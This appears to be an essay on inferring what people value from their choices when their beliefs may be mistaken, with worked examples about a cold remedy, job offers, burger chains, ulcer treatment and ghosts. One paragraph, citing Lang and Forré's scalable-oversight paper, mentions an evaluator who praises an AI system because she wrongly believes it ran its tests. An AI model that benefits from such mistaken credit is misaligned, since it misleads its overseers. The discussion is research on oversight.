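Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a reward plus a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner covers everything between wanting and doing, including false beliefs, poor planning and giving in to temptation. They assume the analyst already knows the person's exact policy and how the world works.

They prove that for any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof needs only the planner that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever an assistant does, its shortfall under some reward that fits the record is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

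One of their examples is a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has convinced her that he has the tens. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two rewards are exact opposites.

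The same thing can happen with the cold remedy, even if people follow the soft-optimal rule. Reverse the two people's real values, so that they hate waking up well (−10) and enjoy the taste (+4), and let their beliefs be 0.4 and 0.2 instead of 0.4 and 0.6:

−10 × 0.4 + 4 = 0

−10 × 0.2 + 4 = 2

These are the log-odds in the record. The analyst can rule out this explanation only by knowing something else, such as that the man is more hopeful about the remedy than the woman.

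Most people would dismiss it because it is so contrived, and one might hope to make that reaction precise by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. They then consider three trivial explanations of a policy:

| Planner | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Ignores the reward and follows the policy | Zero for everything |
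| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

A program for any of the trivial explanations needs little more than a program for the policy. No correct explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because running its planner on its reward produces the policy. So the trivial explanations are always among the simplest. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back also adds very little to a program. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore isn't enough to distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite.

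They also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is much longer than the trivial ones. It would have to specify the size of every bias and explain details such as why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They argue for this but don't prove it. Even if they are wrong, simplicity fails as a guide because it doesn't favor the true reward over its opposite.

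The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character, but they would need to know the true explanation first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because an explanation could combine two trivial ones, using one in half of all situations and the other in the rest.

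People often agree when they judge what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to value and how sensibly they act, and that these assumptions don't come from observation alone. The soft-optimal rule is one such assumption. It excludes a planner that ignores the reward, but if people may believe anything, a single reward can still fit any record of behavior, so the analyst has to assume something more.

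### Fixing what an act costs

The shared error about the cold remedy ended up in k, the value of swallowing it. Suppose the analyst is prepared to assume that k is −4, perhaps because that is what people generally feel about bitter medicine. The analyst still knows that the two beliefs differ by 0.2, which gives u = 10. Then

10b₁ − 4 = 0

10b₂ − 4 = 2

so the beliefs are 0.4 and 0.6, and the shared error is 0.3. The error can no longer hide in k, because the analyst has fixed k in advance.

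A more common assumption is that people care only about outcomes and that acts have no value in themselves, so k is zero. This is reasonable for pressing a button, but for the remedy it gives beliefs of 0 and 0.2. The analyst would conclude that these two hopeful people were too pessimistic by 0.1 on average and would give them the remedy, valuing it at +2 when its real value is −2. Each unit of error in k moves the inferred beliefs by 0.1. An assumed k is inconsistent with the choices only if it is below −8 or above 0, because at least one of the beliefs would then be an impossible probability.

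Assuming that only outcomes matter is also not enough to separate beliefs from values in problems with many steps. The construction that explained everybody's behaviour by their hopes of reaching a prize used a reward that depended only on outcomes. The analyst must also know how much the outcomes are worth, or something about how people's beliefs differ.

Researchers can sometimes look up a firm's costs, but there are no similar records of how much people dislike a taste. According to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization*, researchers can use the prices at which firms are bought and sold, stock market valuations or accounts to determine payoffs that can't be worked out from choices alone. Kalouptsidi did this for bulk shipping. Aguirregabiria gives separate results on what researchers can learn about firms' beliefs from the firms' choices alone, with data on consumer demand,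 and with data on costs.

### Choices near a deadline

A deadline can reveal a shared error, because the future matters less as the deadline approaches. Suppose women receive one job offer a year until they retire at 60, and each offer is either good or poor. In the last year, they accept 95% of good offers (log-odds of 3) and 27% of poor ones (log-odds of −1). No later year depends on these choices, so the log-odds measure how much the women like each job compared with staying at home.

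A year earlier, they accept 59% of poor offers, which is log-odds of 0.37. Having another year ahead of them has added 1.37. They presumably expect that working now will improve their next offer. Under the soft-optimal rule, getting a good offer instead of a poor one in the last year is worth

log(1 + e³) − log(1 + e⁻¹) = 2.74

(discounting hardly matters over one year). So the women must think that taking a poor job raises their chance of a good offer by 1.37/2.74, or 0.5. If the records show that it raises the chance by only 0.2, they all overestimate the effect by 0.3.

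The analyst hasn't compared these women with anyone else, and they might all hold the same belief. A liking for poor jobs wouldn't explain the 59%, because the women would still have that liking in their last year, when they accept only 27%.

An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, turn this into a general method. They assume that rewards and beliefs stay the same from year to year. If Δ stands for the change from one year to the next, the reward cancels and leaves

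Δ log [ πₜ(a|s) / πₜ(a*|s) ] = β Σ [ b(s′|s,a) − b(s′|s,a*) ] ΔVₜ₊₁(s′)

where a* is a standard action, such as staying at home. The analyst doesn't observe the values V, but they follow the Bellman equation too, and with enough years of data the analyst can eliminate them and solve for the beliefs. With three situations, this takes six consecutive years, or four if the record includes the last decision before the deadline. The choices must also change enough over those years, which the analyst can check directly.

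Even then, the method gives only differences between beliefs, so An and colleagues have to assume that people's beliefs about one action in one situation are known, for example because they are correct. To support assumptions like this, they cite a survey in which people's expectations of survival matched the official statistics at age 68.

If that one belief is wrong, all the estimated beliefs shift by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change. Suppose the women also think that staying at home gives them a 30% chance of a good offer and that working gives them 80%. The difference is still one half, so they make the same choices and the analyst infers the same reward. The analyst would be wrong only about how mistaken the women are.

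The analysis depends more on the assumption that rewards stay constant. The women may know that taking a poor job raises their chances by only 0.2, but mind poor jobs more as they get older. If the reward for a poor job fell from −0.18 to −1 in their last year, they would make exactly the same choices. And if they gradually learned the true chances, the analyst would be fitting one belief to people who held several.

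### What women expected to earn

An and colleagues applied their method to American survey data on 1,767 women aged 39 to 60, treating 60 as the last age at which a woman decides whether to work. They sorted household income into low (up to $17,000 a year), medium, and high (above $150,000). They assumed that all the women had the same beliefs, and that high-income households in which the wife worked had correct ones.

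The estimated beliefs were far from the truth. Among medium-income households in which the wife worked, 92.1% still had a medium income the next year, but the estimates imply that these households thought the chance of this was only 55.6%. High-income households in which the wife didn't work seemed to think they had a 45% chance of dropping to a low income within a year, when the real figure was 0.7%.

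It is hard to believe that people with more than $150,000 a year saw a nearly even chance of soon having less than $17,000. This estimate of their beliefs may instead result from the model's assumption that the reward for staying at home is zero at every level of income, which implies that a household with a wife at home is no better off with $150,000 than with $17,000. The same assumption was harmless in the example of the job offers, because an offer that a woman turns down makes no difference to her day. But if a good year also made staying at home better by 4.1, a good year would be worth 6.84 more than a poor one, and the women's choices would fit a belief of 1.37/6.84, which is the correct 0.2.

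The choices may also contain little information about the beliefs. An and colleagues calculated that if a 55-year-old woman with a low income had correct beliefs, her chance of working would rise only from 45.9% to 47.5%. When such mistaken beliefs barely affect choices, small changes in the choices produce large errors in the estimated beliefs. In one simulation with 2,500 people, the estimate of one believed probability had a standard error of 0.37, so it was consistent with nearly any belief.

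The reward estimates were better in the simulations. When the simulated people had false beliefs and the analyst assumed their beliefs were correct, the three estimated rewards were off by 27%, 40% and 22%. The errors didn't shrink as the sample grew from 300 people to 2,500. This is what one would expect if the reward estimates had absorbed the false beliefs.

An and colleagues also have a version for decisions without a deadline. It requires people to be right about one variable, such as the general level of prices, and their reward to change linearly with it. Any curve in their log-odds as prices rise must then come from what they expect to happen later. The analyst must also know everything people believe about one of the actions. This version fails if the reward is curved, for example if people hardly notice small price rises but hate large ones.

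### Something that changes beliefs but not payoffs

An analyst may know of something that affects what people expect but not what they want. Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020), in *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, apply this idea to firms that must guess what their competitors will do.

Suppose a burger chain is deciding where to open restaurants. A location is worth 3 to the chain if its rival isn't there and −2 if it is, so the rival's presence costs the chain 5. If the chain thinks the rival will be there with probability B, its log-odds of opening are 3 − 5B. The rival is more likely to open near its existing restaurants, so the distance to them affects B. Assume the distance doesn't otherwise affect the chain's profits.

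| Distance from the rival's restaurants | Real chance that the rival opens | Chance the chain believes | Log-odds that the chain opens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near | 0.8 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Far | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the chain is right about every location, the log-odds should fall on a straight line when plotted against the real chances. The line through the near and medium locations gives log-odds of 2.5 for the far ones, but the recorded value is 0.5, so an analyst can reject the assumption. If the analyst knows that the chain is right about the near and medium locations, the payoffs of 3 and −5 can be calculated from those two, and the chain's belief about the far locations is then (3 − 0.5)/5 = 0.5.

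If the analyst assumes that the chain is right everywhere and fits a line to all three points, the rival seems to cost the chain only 2.3 instead of 5. The chain ignores how safe distant locations really are, and the analyst takes this as a sign that it doesn't much mind competition.

Aguirregabiria and Magesan found something similar in real data on how McDonald's and Burger King expanded in the United Kingdom, according to the survey of dynamic games. They assumed that each firm's beliefs were correct for markets near its competitor's existing restaurants, but could be wrong for markets far from them. They found significant evidence that Burger King's beliefs were biased. Assuming that beliefs were unbiased made competition look much less important than it was.

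The method needs known beliefs at two points to find both payoffs. The test that detected the problem in the burger chain example would not have detected the shared error about the two strengths of the cold remedy, because log-odds still fall on a straight line when people double every chance.

The competitor's restaurants may also affect more than beliefs. Those nearby might have given local people a taste for burgers, or already hired the best staff. In that case, distance from them affects profits directly, and an analyst who overlooks this will mistake that effect for a belief about the competitor.

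### Modelling how people come to believe things

An analyst who knows why people are wrong may be able to calculate what they believe. Suppose the remedy raises anyone's chance of waking up well by 20 percentage points. Without it, the woman would have woken up well after 20% of her colds and the man after 40% of his. Both credit the remedy with every recovery that follows it, so she believes it works 40% of the time and he believes it works 60% of the time. An analyst who knows they make this mistake, and has a record of how often each recovers unaided, can work out these beliefs without asking them.

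The model doesn't have to be exactly right. If the analyst assumed that people credited the remedy with only half of their natural recoveries, the beliefs in the model would come out as 0.3 and 0.4, and the analyst would infer that u is 20 and k is −6. Both numbers are wrong, but they give the correct value of taking the remedy at its true chance, 20 × 0.2 − 6 = −2, because someone who never recovered unaided would have a correct belief under either version of the model. Both versions therefore give the same prediction of what a well-informed person would do.

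The analyst does worse if the model leaves out a cause that affects everyone. Suppose both people have also read a sceptical newspaper article that made them 0.25 less hopeful, so their actual beliefs are 0.15 and 0.35. Their choices would then imply that k is −1.5, and the remedy would make them slightly better off, at +0.5. The analyst, who hasn't heard of the article, still calculates −2 and withholds the remedy.

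*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling the beliefs of people who judge the work of an AI system they don't fully understand. For example, an evaluator may praise the system because she wrongly thinks it ran its tests. The paper analyses when a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs is enough to recover her values and when some ambiguity remains.

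In the remedy example, ambiguity can remain even if the analyst has a perfect model of everyone's beliefs. Suppose they all put the chance at 0.5 and their log-odds are 1, so the analyst knows that 0.5u + k = 1. At the true chance of 0.2, the remedy is worth 0.2u + k, which is 1 − 0.3u. This is −2 if u is 10, and +0.4 if u is 2. The analyst has found the shared error but still doesn't know whether these people should take the remedy. Because they all hold the same belief, the analyst can't tell from their choices how much a difference in belief matters to them.

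### Assigning probabilities to known biases

An analyst who can't settle on one model might list several known biases and give each a probability. For the remedy, the list might contain two possibilities. Either people are right on average, so k is −1, or they credit the remedy with every recovery, so k is −4. Both fit the recorded choices perfectly, so the choices don't change the probability of either, as in Clifton's ultimatum game.

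If q is the chance that people are right on average, the expected value of giving them the remedy is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−2) = 3q − 2

The assistant should give it to them only if q is more than two thirds. Psychologists may know enough about how people judge medicines to put q well below that, but this knowledge comes from outside the record. The record can help only when the listed biases would lead people to make different choices, as the gambler's fallacy and the hot-hand fallacy do.

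Assuming the wrong bias can lead to serious errors about what a person values. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference*, simulated people with various systematic biases and tried to infer their rewards. Treating a biased person as merely noisy could give worse results than ignoring her behaviour and relying on what the analyst already believed. But with the right model of her bias, her choices could reveal more about her reward than a rational person's would. For example, if we know that the woman thinks dancing brings rain, her dancing can be evidence that she wants rain.

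### Limiting how wrong people can be

All these assumptions require the analyst to know something specific. A more cautious analyst might assume only that people's beliefs aren't too far from the truth. In the remedy example, the analyst would choose a limit and keep every explanation in which neither person's belief differs from 0.2 by more than the limit.

| Largest error allowed in anyone's belief | Shared error (m) | k | Value of taking the remedy at the true chance |
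| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | No explanation fits | | |
| 0.1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.1 | −2 to 0 | 0 to +2 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.3 | −4 to 0 | −2 to +2 |
| No limit | −0.1 to 0.7 | −8 to 0 | −6 to +2 |

A limit of 0.05 is impossible, because the two people disagree by 0.2 and can't both be that close to the truth. With a limit of 0.1, the analyst gets a single answer, which is wrong. With a limit of 0.2, the analyst still finds no reason to withhold the remedy. The possible answers include the truth only when the limit reaches 0.4, and by then the analyst can't tell whether the remedy is good or bad for these people.

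*Robust identification of investor beliefs* (Chen, Hansen and Hansen, 2020) applies this approach to financial markets. The price of a share depends on what investors expect and on how much they dislike risk. Economists who assume that investors' expectations are correct often have to conclude that investors are extremely averse to risk, or else that the model is wrong. The paper instead lets investors' probabilities differ from the real ones. It multiplies the real probability of each outcome by a factor N, which averages 1, and requires prices to be consistent with the new probabilities.

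A huge number of factors satisfy this requirement. To narrow them down, the researchers limit the *relative entropy*, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is calculated as the average of N log N. They then calculate the lowest and highest values that investors' expectations could have. If a survey has asked investors about only some of their expectations, the analyst can still use the answers to narrow the range further. *Robust inference for moment condition models without rational expectations*, from the University of Chicago, takes a similar approach and constructs confidence sets for the quantities that the data can't determine exactly.

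For the remedy, the relative entropy is

b log (b / 0.2) + (1 − b) log ((1 − b) / 0.8)

which is 0.10 for the woman's belief of 0.4 and 0.38 for the man's 0.6. An economist might defend a limit on it by arguing that people who see many outcomes would notice a large error. That works better for investors who watch prices every day than for someone who has two colds a year.

This measure also can't represent people who expect something that never happens, because Chen, Hansen and Hansen multiply the true probabilities by some factor, and zero times any factor is still zero. They could describe a gambler who thinks tails is due, since tails is always possible. But a ball that leaves a curved tube never keeps curving on a flat table, so someone who expects it to is infinitely far from the truth by this measure, and any limit would exclude her. An analyst would have to measure her error in other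 units, such as centimetres.

### Which assumptions the choices can contradict

The assumptions differ in how much they demand and in whether a record of choices could show that they are false.

| Assumption | What the analyst must know beforehand | Choices that would contradict it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cost of the act is known | The cost, and how far apart people's beliefs are | Choices that imply a probability below 0 or above 1 |
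| Rewards and beliefs are constant before a deadline | One belief, and how patient people are | Changes in extra years that no constant belief could produce |
| Something affects beliefs but not payoffs | Beliefs at two points | Choices at a third point that imply an impossible probability |
| People form beliefs in a known way | The process and what people have experienced | A third person whose choices don't fit the beliefs the process gives her |
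| People have one of several known biases | The probability of each | Choices that fit none of the biases |
| Beliefs are within some distance of the truth | The distance | Choices that fit only if someone is further away |

The last assumption is the weakest, because a generous enough limit rules out almost nothing. Fixing the cost is among the strongest, since it reduces the range of answers for the remedy to a single number. But a strong assumption isn't always easy to refute. Setting k to zero gave an exact answer that fitted every choice but was wrong by 4. The much less specific assumption that nobody was wrong by more than 0.05 failed at once.

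An analyst with more data than the method needs can often check its assumptions. The women's job offers gave just enough information to find one belief. With a third year before the deadline, the analyst could work out the belief again and see whether the two answers agreed. An and colleagues needed six years of data and had up to 17 for some women. They tested whether choices had changed enough for the method to work, but this doesn't test whether beliefs and rewards had stayed the same. Data from several people in different circumstances can provide extra equations, just as extra years can.

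As at the clinic, a failed test doesn't show which assumption is wrong. The burger chain might know the real chances and find that distant restaurants cost 2 more to supply. Its log-odds there would then be 3 − 0.5 − 2, which is also 0.5. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that an analyst who will give up every other assumption can keep any reward they favour, whatever people do.

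## Misconceptions that the investigator shares

To compare people's beliefs with the truth, an analyst needs a source for the truth. In the cold remedy example, the analyst had read the trial and knew that the remedy works one time in five. Suppose instead that there had been no trial and the analyst believed, like most people, that it works half the time.

When the analyst asks the two people what they expect, they say 40% and 60%, so they seem to be right on average. If the analyst then tells them the chance is 50%, both believe it, and average use rises from 69% to 73%, as the analyst predicted. The doctors say 50% too. All three checks seem to rule out a shared error.

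The analyst still gets the reward right. The beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6 are the ones these people hold, so the equations give u = 10 and k = −4. In general, the analyst's estimate of k is

k̂ = k + u(b̄ − p̂)

where b̄ is people's average belief and p̂ is the chance the analyst believes in. What the estimate absorbs is the distance between people and the analyst, which here is zero.

The advice is still wrong. An assistant with the analyst's beliefs would value the remedy at 10 × 0.5 − 4 = +1 and hand it over, although it is worth −2. The earlier analyst, who knew the true chance but assumed that everyone else did too, also got +1. The new mistake is easier to repair, because once someone runs a trial, the analyst can replace 0.5 with 0.2 and get the right answer.

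The analyst will misread anyone who knows better. Suppose a woman has worked out from her own records that the chance is 0.2, so she takes the remedy for only 12% of her colds. An analyst who assumes that she believes 0.5 will calculate her k as −7 and conclude that she dislikes the taste unusually strongly. If she then believes the analyst's information, she will take the remedy for 73% of her colds, and the analyst will think the experiment has corrected a mistake of hers.

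### Ulcers before 1983

Something like this happened with peptic ulcers, which are open sores in the lining of the stomach or the first part of the small intestine. According to *Knowledge About Causes of Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1997), by the US public health agency CDC, people used to blame ulcers mainly on excess acid, diet, smoking and stress. In 1983, the Australian physicians Barry Marshall and Robin Warren reported a link with a bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori*. The CDC later estimated that the bacterium causes at least 90% of ulcers and that one or two weeks of antibiotics cure most infections.

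Fineberg and Pearlman (1981), in *Benefit-and-Cost Analysis of Medical Interventions*, show what a careful investigator thought just before the discovery. They reviewed ulcer treatment for the US Congress, focusing on cimetidine, a new drug that reduces stomach acid. They described acid as necessary for ulcers and said that treatments aimed to reduce it or its effects. They listed antacids, two kinds of acid-reducing drug and several operations, but not antibiotics.

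A survey of beliefs wouldn't have exposed the error. In *Survey of Public Knowledge about Digestive Health and Diseases*, Kreps, Ruben and colleagues asked 1,250 Americans in May 1983 whether they agreed with a set of statements, partly to find out which myths they believed. The statement about peptic ulcers said that business executives are no more likely than other people to get them. The researchers counted this as true, and 52% of people disagreed. None of the statements they list mentions infection. People also had little chance of hearing a different view, since 84% called talking to their doctor a very useful source of information.

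To see what an observer of the time would have inferred, suppose that a strict diet does nothing to prevent ulcers from coming back. Avoiding a relapse is worth 10 to every patient, and following the diet is worth −2. One patient thinks the diet lowers her chance of a relapse by 40 percentage points, so her log-odds of following it are 2, and she follows it on 88% of days. Another has noticed that her ulcer comes back whatever she eats, so her log-odds are −2, and she follows it on 12% of days. Each observer in the next table assumes that patients share his or her own belief about the diet.

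| | Value of the diet inferred by an observer who thinks it works | Value inferred by an observer who knows it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient who believes in the diet | −2 (correct) | +2 |
| Patient who doesn't | −6 | −2 (correct) |

The observer who thinks the diet works understands the first patient's tastes but would encourage her to stay on a useless diet. The same observer thinks the second patient minds bland food three times as much as she actually does, and might conclude that she cares more about taste than her health. An observer with today's knowledge would wrongly decide that the first patient likes bland food.

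The shared belief also makes it hard to tell what patients want for its own sake. If everyone is sure that less acid means fewer ulcers, a patient who wants less acid behaves just like one who wants fewer ulcers. An observer who is equally sure has no reason to ask what the patient would do if reducing acid didn't prevent ulcers. According to *Five Advances for Benign Foregut Surgery in the Last 50 Years*, the discovery of the bacterium led to the end of planned ulcer surgery by the early 1990s. An observer who had recorded a desire for less acid would have expected patients to keep asking for surgery to reduce it.

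Fineberg and Pearlman recommended choosing between cimetidine and antacids according to each patient's "preferences and personality". They judged cimetidine less troublesome but riskier, so the choice could reveal how a patient weighed trouble against risk, but not how she felt about antibiotics. If a patient in 1980 had worked out that bacteria caused her ulcer and asked for antibiotics, an observer who knew only about acid would have had to suppose that she liked taking them.

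Comparing patients with doctors would not have revealed the misconception about ulcers in 1980, but it might have later. By the mid-1990s, about 90% of the physicians surveyed named the bacterium as the main cause of ulcers. In 1997, only 27% of the public knew that an infection could cause them, and 60% still blamed stress. But the analyst would have had to ask doctors what they believed, because their prescriptions were slow to change. CDC's *History of Ulcer Diagnosis and Treatment* reports that in 1995 about 75% of ulcer patients were still getting mainly acid-reducing drugs, and only 5% were getting antibiotics.

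Infection doesn't fully explain ulcers, and the old view was partly right. *Is Helicobacter pylori Infection the Primary Cause of Duodenal Ulceration* points out that the infection is common but fewer than 10% of people ever get a duodenal ulcer, so other factors must matter too. *Stress-induced hemorrhagic gastric ulcer after successful Helicobacter pylori eradication* describes two patients who developed bleeding ulcers under psychological stress after treatment had cleared the infection. *Evidence-based clinical practice guidelines for peptic ulcer disease 2026* still suggests acid-reducing drugs to prevent relapses of ulcers that neither the bacterium nor anti-inflammatory painkillers explain. An analyst who treats every patient's worry about stress as a mistake would be overcorrecting.

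### Evidence that doesn't depend on the investigator's beliefs

An investigator can count relapses without knowing what causes them. *The Care of Peptic Ulcer Patients*, a physician's account of treatment aimed at acid, describes a follow-up of 178 people 5 to 12 years after medical treatment for stomach ulcers. The doctors had considered this group the most suitable for such treatment. Only 42 had no recurrence, and 57 had needed an operation to remove part of the stomach. A doctor who expected a fifth of the group to relapse would have predicted about 36 relapses, but 136 people relapsed.

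The physician's disappointment is evidence of what doctors had expected. But a failed prediction doesn't show which belief was wrong. The physician decided that bed rest did cure ulcers and that the remaining problem was to stop them from returning. The account even attributes the failure of strict diets to acid, on the grounds that patients worried about finding suitable food in restaurants and the worry made their stomachs produce more acid.

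Fineberg and Pearlman reported that patients who stopped taking cimetidine seemed to relapse at the same rate as if they had never had the long-term treatment. We now have a good explanation, which is that the drug reduced the acid but left the infection in place. At the time, the relapses fitted the view that ulcers were a chronic disease.

Patients' reactions to results are another source of evidence. If someone gives up a diet after her ulcer returns, she may have expected the diet to work and changed her mind. An observer who still believes in the diet might instead think that she got tired of bland food. To separate these explanations, the observer could compare her with patients who have followed the diet for just as long without a relapse. Boredom should affect both groups equally, so if the patients who relapsed give up more often, the relapse probably changed what they believed.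 (It may also have put them in a bad mood.)

### Testing beliefs against recorded outcomes

*Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* turns the comparison with outcomes into a formal test. The analyst records which option a person picks from a menu and what happens afterwards, over many occasions and many menus. The person's beliefs and tastes may vary between occasions. The analyst uses the way the person's choices change with the menu to work out which combinations of belief and taste the person sometimes has.

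Let ρ(s|f,A) be how often outcome s occurs when she picks option f from menu A. If her beliefs are correct, these frequencies must equal a weighted average of the beliefs she holds when her beliefs and tastes together would lead her to pick f from A.

Suppose a doctor sees patients whose ulcers have just healed, and all of them get the same aftercare. For each patient, she chooses between winning a dollar if the ulcer stays away for a year and winning a dollar with a known chance x. By varying x, the analyst finds that she thinks half of her patients each have a 90% chance of staying well and the other half each have a 70% chance.

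When x is 80%, she bets only on the patients to whom she gives 90%. If her beliefs are correct, 90% of those patients should stay well. If only 60% do, she is too hopeful about them by 30 percentage points. The analyst can calculate this without an opinion about ulcers, and would get the same result even if equally hopeful.

The menus have to vary because some are uninformative. When x is 60%, she bets on every patient, so any overall frequency between 70% and 90% would be consistent with her beliefs. If the true chances for her two groups were 85% and 65%, she would be too optimistic about both, but the overall frequency of 75% would still fall within that range. The bets at 80% would reveal the mistake, because 85% of the patients she bet on would stay well instead of 90%.

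The test also needs a lot of data. The theory assumes that the analyst knows long-run frequencies exactly. With only 100 bets, the standard error of a frequency of 90% is 3 percentage points, so the analyst couldn't confidently rule out chance as the cause of a 5-point gap. The doctor and the analyst must both be able to verify the outcome, and the menu the analyst offers must not affect how often it occurs. As with other bets, a dollar must also be worth the same to the doctor whatever happens to the patient.

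The analyst doesn't have to observe the outcome directly, but must know how reliable the available signs are. Fineberg and Pearlman noted that relief from pain is a poor guide to whether an ulcer has healed. Suppose pain goes away in 90% of patients who have healed and in 50% of those who haven't. If 70% of patients are free of pain, the share h who have healed satisfies

0.9h + 0.5(1 − h) = 0.7

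so h is one half. An analyst who shares the doctors' mistaken belief that painless ulcers have healed would put it at 70%. The investigator's own error can therefore come back through the way the investigator reads the record.

Someone can also pass the test with a false theory. A doctor who correctly expects three quarters of her patients to relapse may still be wrong that acid causes their ulcers. The test covers only beliefs about events that the person doesn't influence, so it can't check a belief that diet prevents ulcers, which is about the effect of an action. To check that belief, an investigator would have to assign patients to the diet at random and compare their relapses with those of other patients. Even experiments like this couldn't have shown that antibiotics work until somebody thought of trying them.

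### Outcomes that nobody counts

Beliefs about rare outcomes are hard to test because so few cases occur. Suppose everyone, including the investigator, thinks that a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, when it really harms one in 1,000. Among 178 patients, there would be an 84% chance of seeing no harm. If everyone were right, the chance would be 98%. Seeing no harm is therefore weak evidence about which rate is correct, and the investigator would need about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. The patients wouldn't be surprised either, since almost all of them would be fine.

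People make choices before the distant outcomes have happened. In 1981, cimetidine had been on sale in the United States for four years, and the available studies of long-term treatment lasted at most a year. Fineberg and Pearlman acknowledged that nobody knew what longer use would do. If patients and doctors had all been too optimistic about the effects after 20 years, they would have had no results to reveal the mistake and no reason to change treatment.

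An outcome can also be common and immediate but missing from the record. If doctors don't check which patients have a stomach infection, no analysis of their files will show that those patients are the ones who relapse. Fineberg and Pearlman's summary mentions bacteria in the stomach, but as something that cimetidine might affect. The investigator's beliefs influence what people write down, so even a simple count partly depends on those beliefs.

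People can care about outcomes they never observe. Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) gives the example of people who pay to have their names engraved on a plaque on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. They would be unhappy if someone removed the plaque just before launch, but they might never find out. They could spend the rest of their lives wrongly believing the plaque was there, without ever being surprised.

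### Caring about things that don't exist

Wentworth argues that people's values concern *latent variables*, things they infer rather than observe. Someone who wants her friends to be happy isn't satisfied if they only look happy. But she can describe what she wants only in terms of her own picture of the world, and that picture may include things that don't exist. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy.

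This makes it hard to help her. An assistant that adopts her false picture of the world will make bad predictions, but one with a more accurate picture will find no ghosts whose happiness it could improve. Wentworth's *pointers problem* is the task of finding what, if anything, her ideas correspond to in the real world.

The ulcer patients were wrong about what caused their pain, but the pain was real. Once doctors discovered the cause, patients could pursue the same goal in a better way.

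Suppose a woman leaves supper out most nights for her grandfather's ghost. She values the trouble at −2 and looking after him at 4. She is certain that the food helps him, so her log-odds of leaving it are 2, and she does so on 88% of nights. An analyst might treat her belief in the ghost as an ordinary mistaken probability and set the chance that the food helps him to zero. Her log-odds would then fall to −2, and she would usually leave nothing out.

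That may be the right answer, if all she wanted was to feed him. But she may also have wanted to honour his memory, in which case she might go on leaving the food after she stopped believing in the ghost. As long as she believed, both explanations fitted her behaviour equally well. The analyst can't work out which one is right just from knowing that there are no ghosts. She may not know either, because she has never had to separate the two.

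A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* replies that people don't have one fixed picture of the world. They are learners who consider many possibilities, so their values should make sense under each of them. The reviewer proposes that a person's reward r applies to the states of a vague, basic picture. Each more detailed hypothesis comes with a map ι that assigns its states to states of the basic picture, so the reward for a detailed state s is

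r(ι(s))

The woman's basic picture might represent only whether her grandfather is all right. If there are ghosts, he is all right when he has had his supper, but if there are none, she might consider him all right because he can no longer suffer. Her value would then survive the loss of her belief in ghosts, and she could stop leaving out food without feeling that she had abandoned him.

This works if her basic picture is vague enough to fit a world without ghosts. But in the reviewer's proposal, the basic picture never changes. If it contains the ghost, a hypothesis without ghosts may have nothing suitable to map onto it. Even if a suitable map exists, an analyst can't learn it from her suppers. She is certain that ghosts are real, so what she would count as "all right" in a world without them has never affected what she does.
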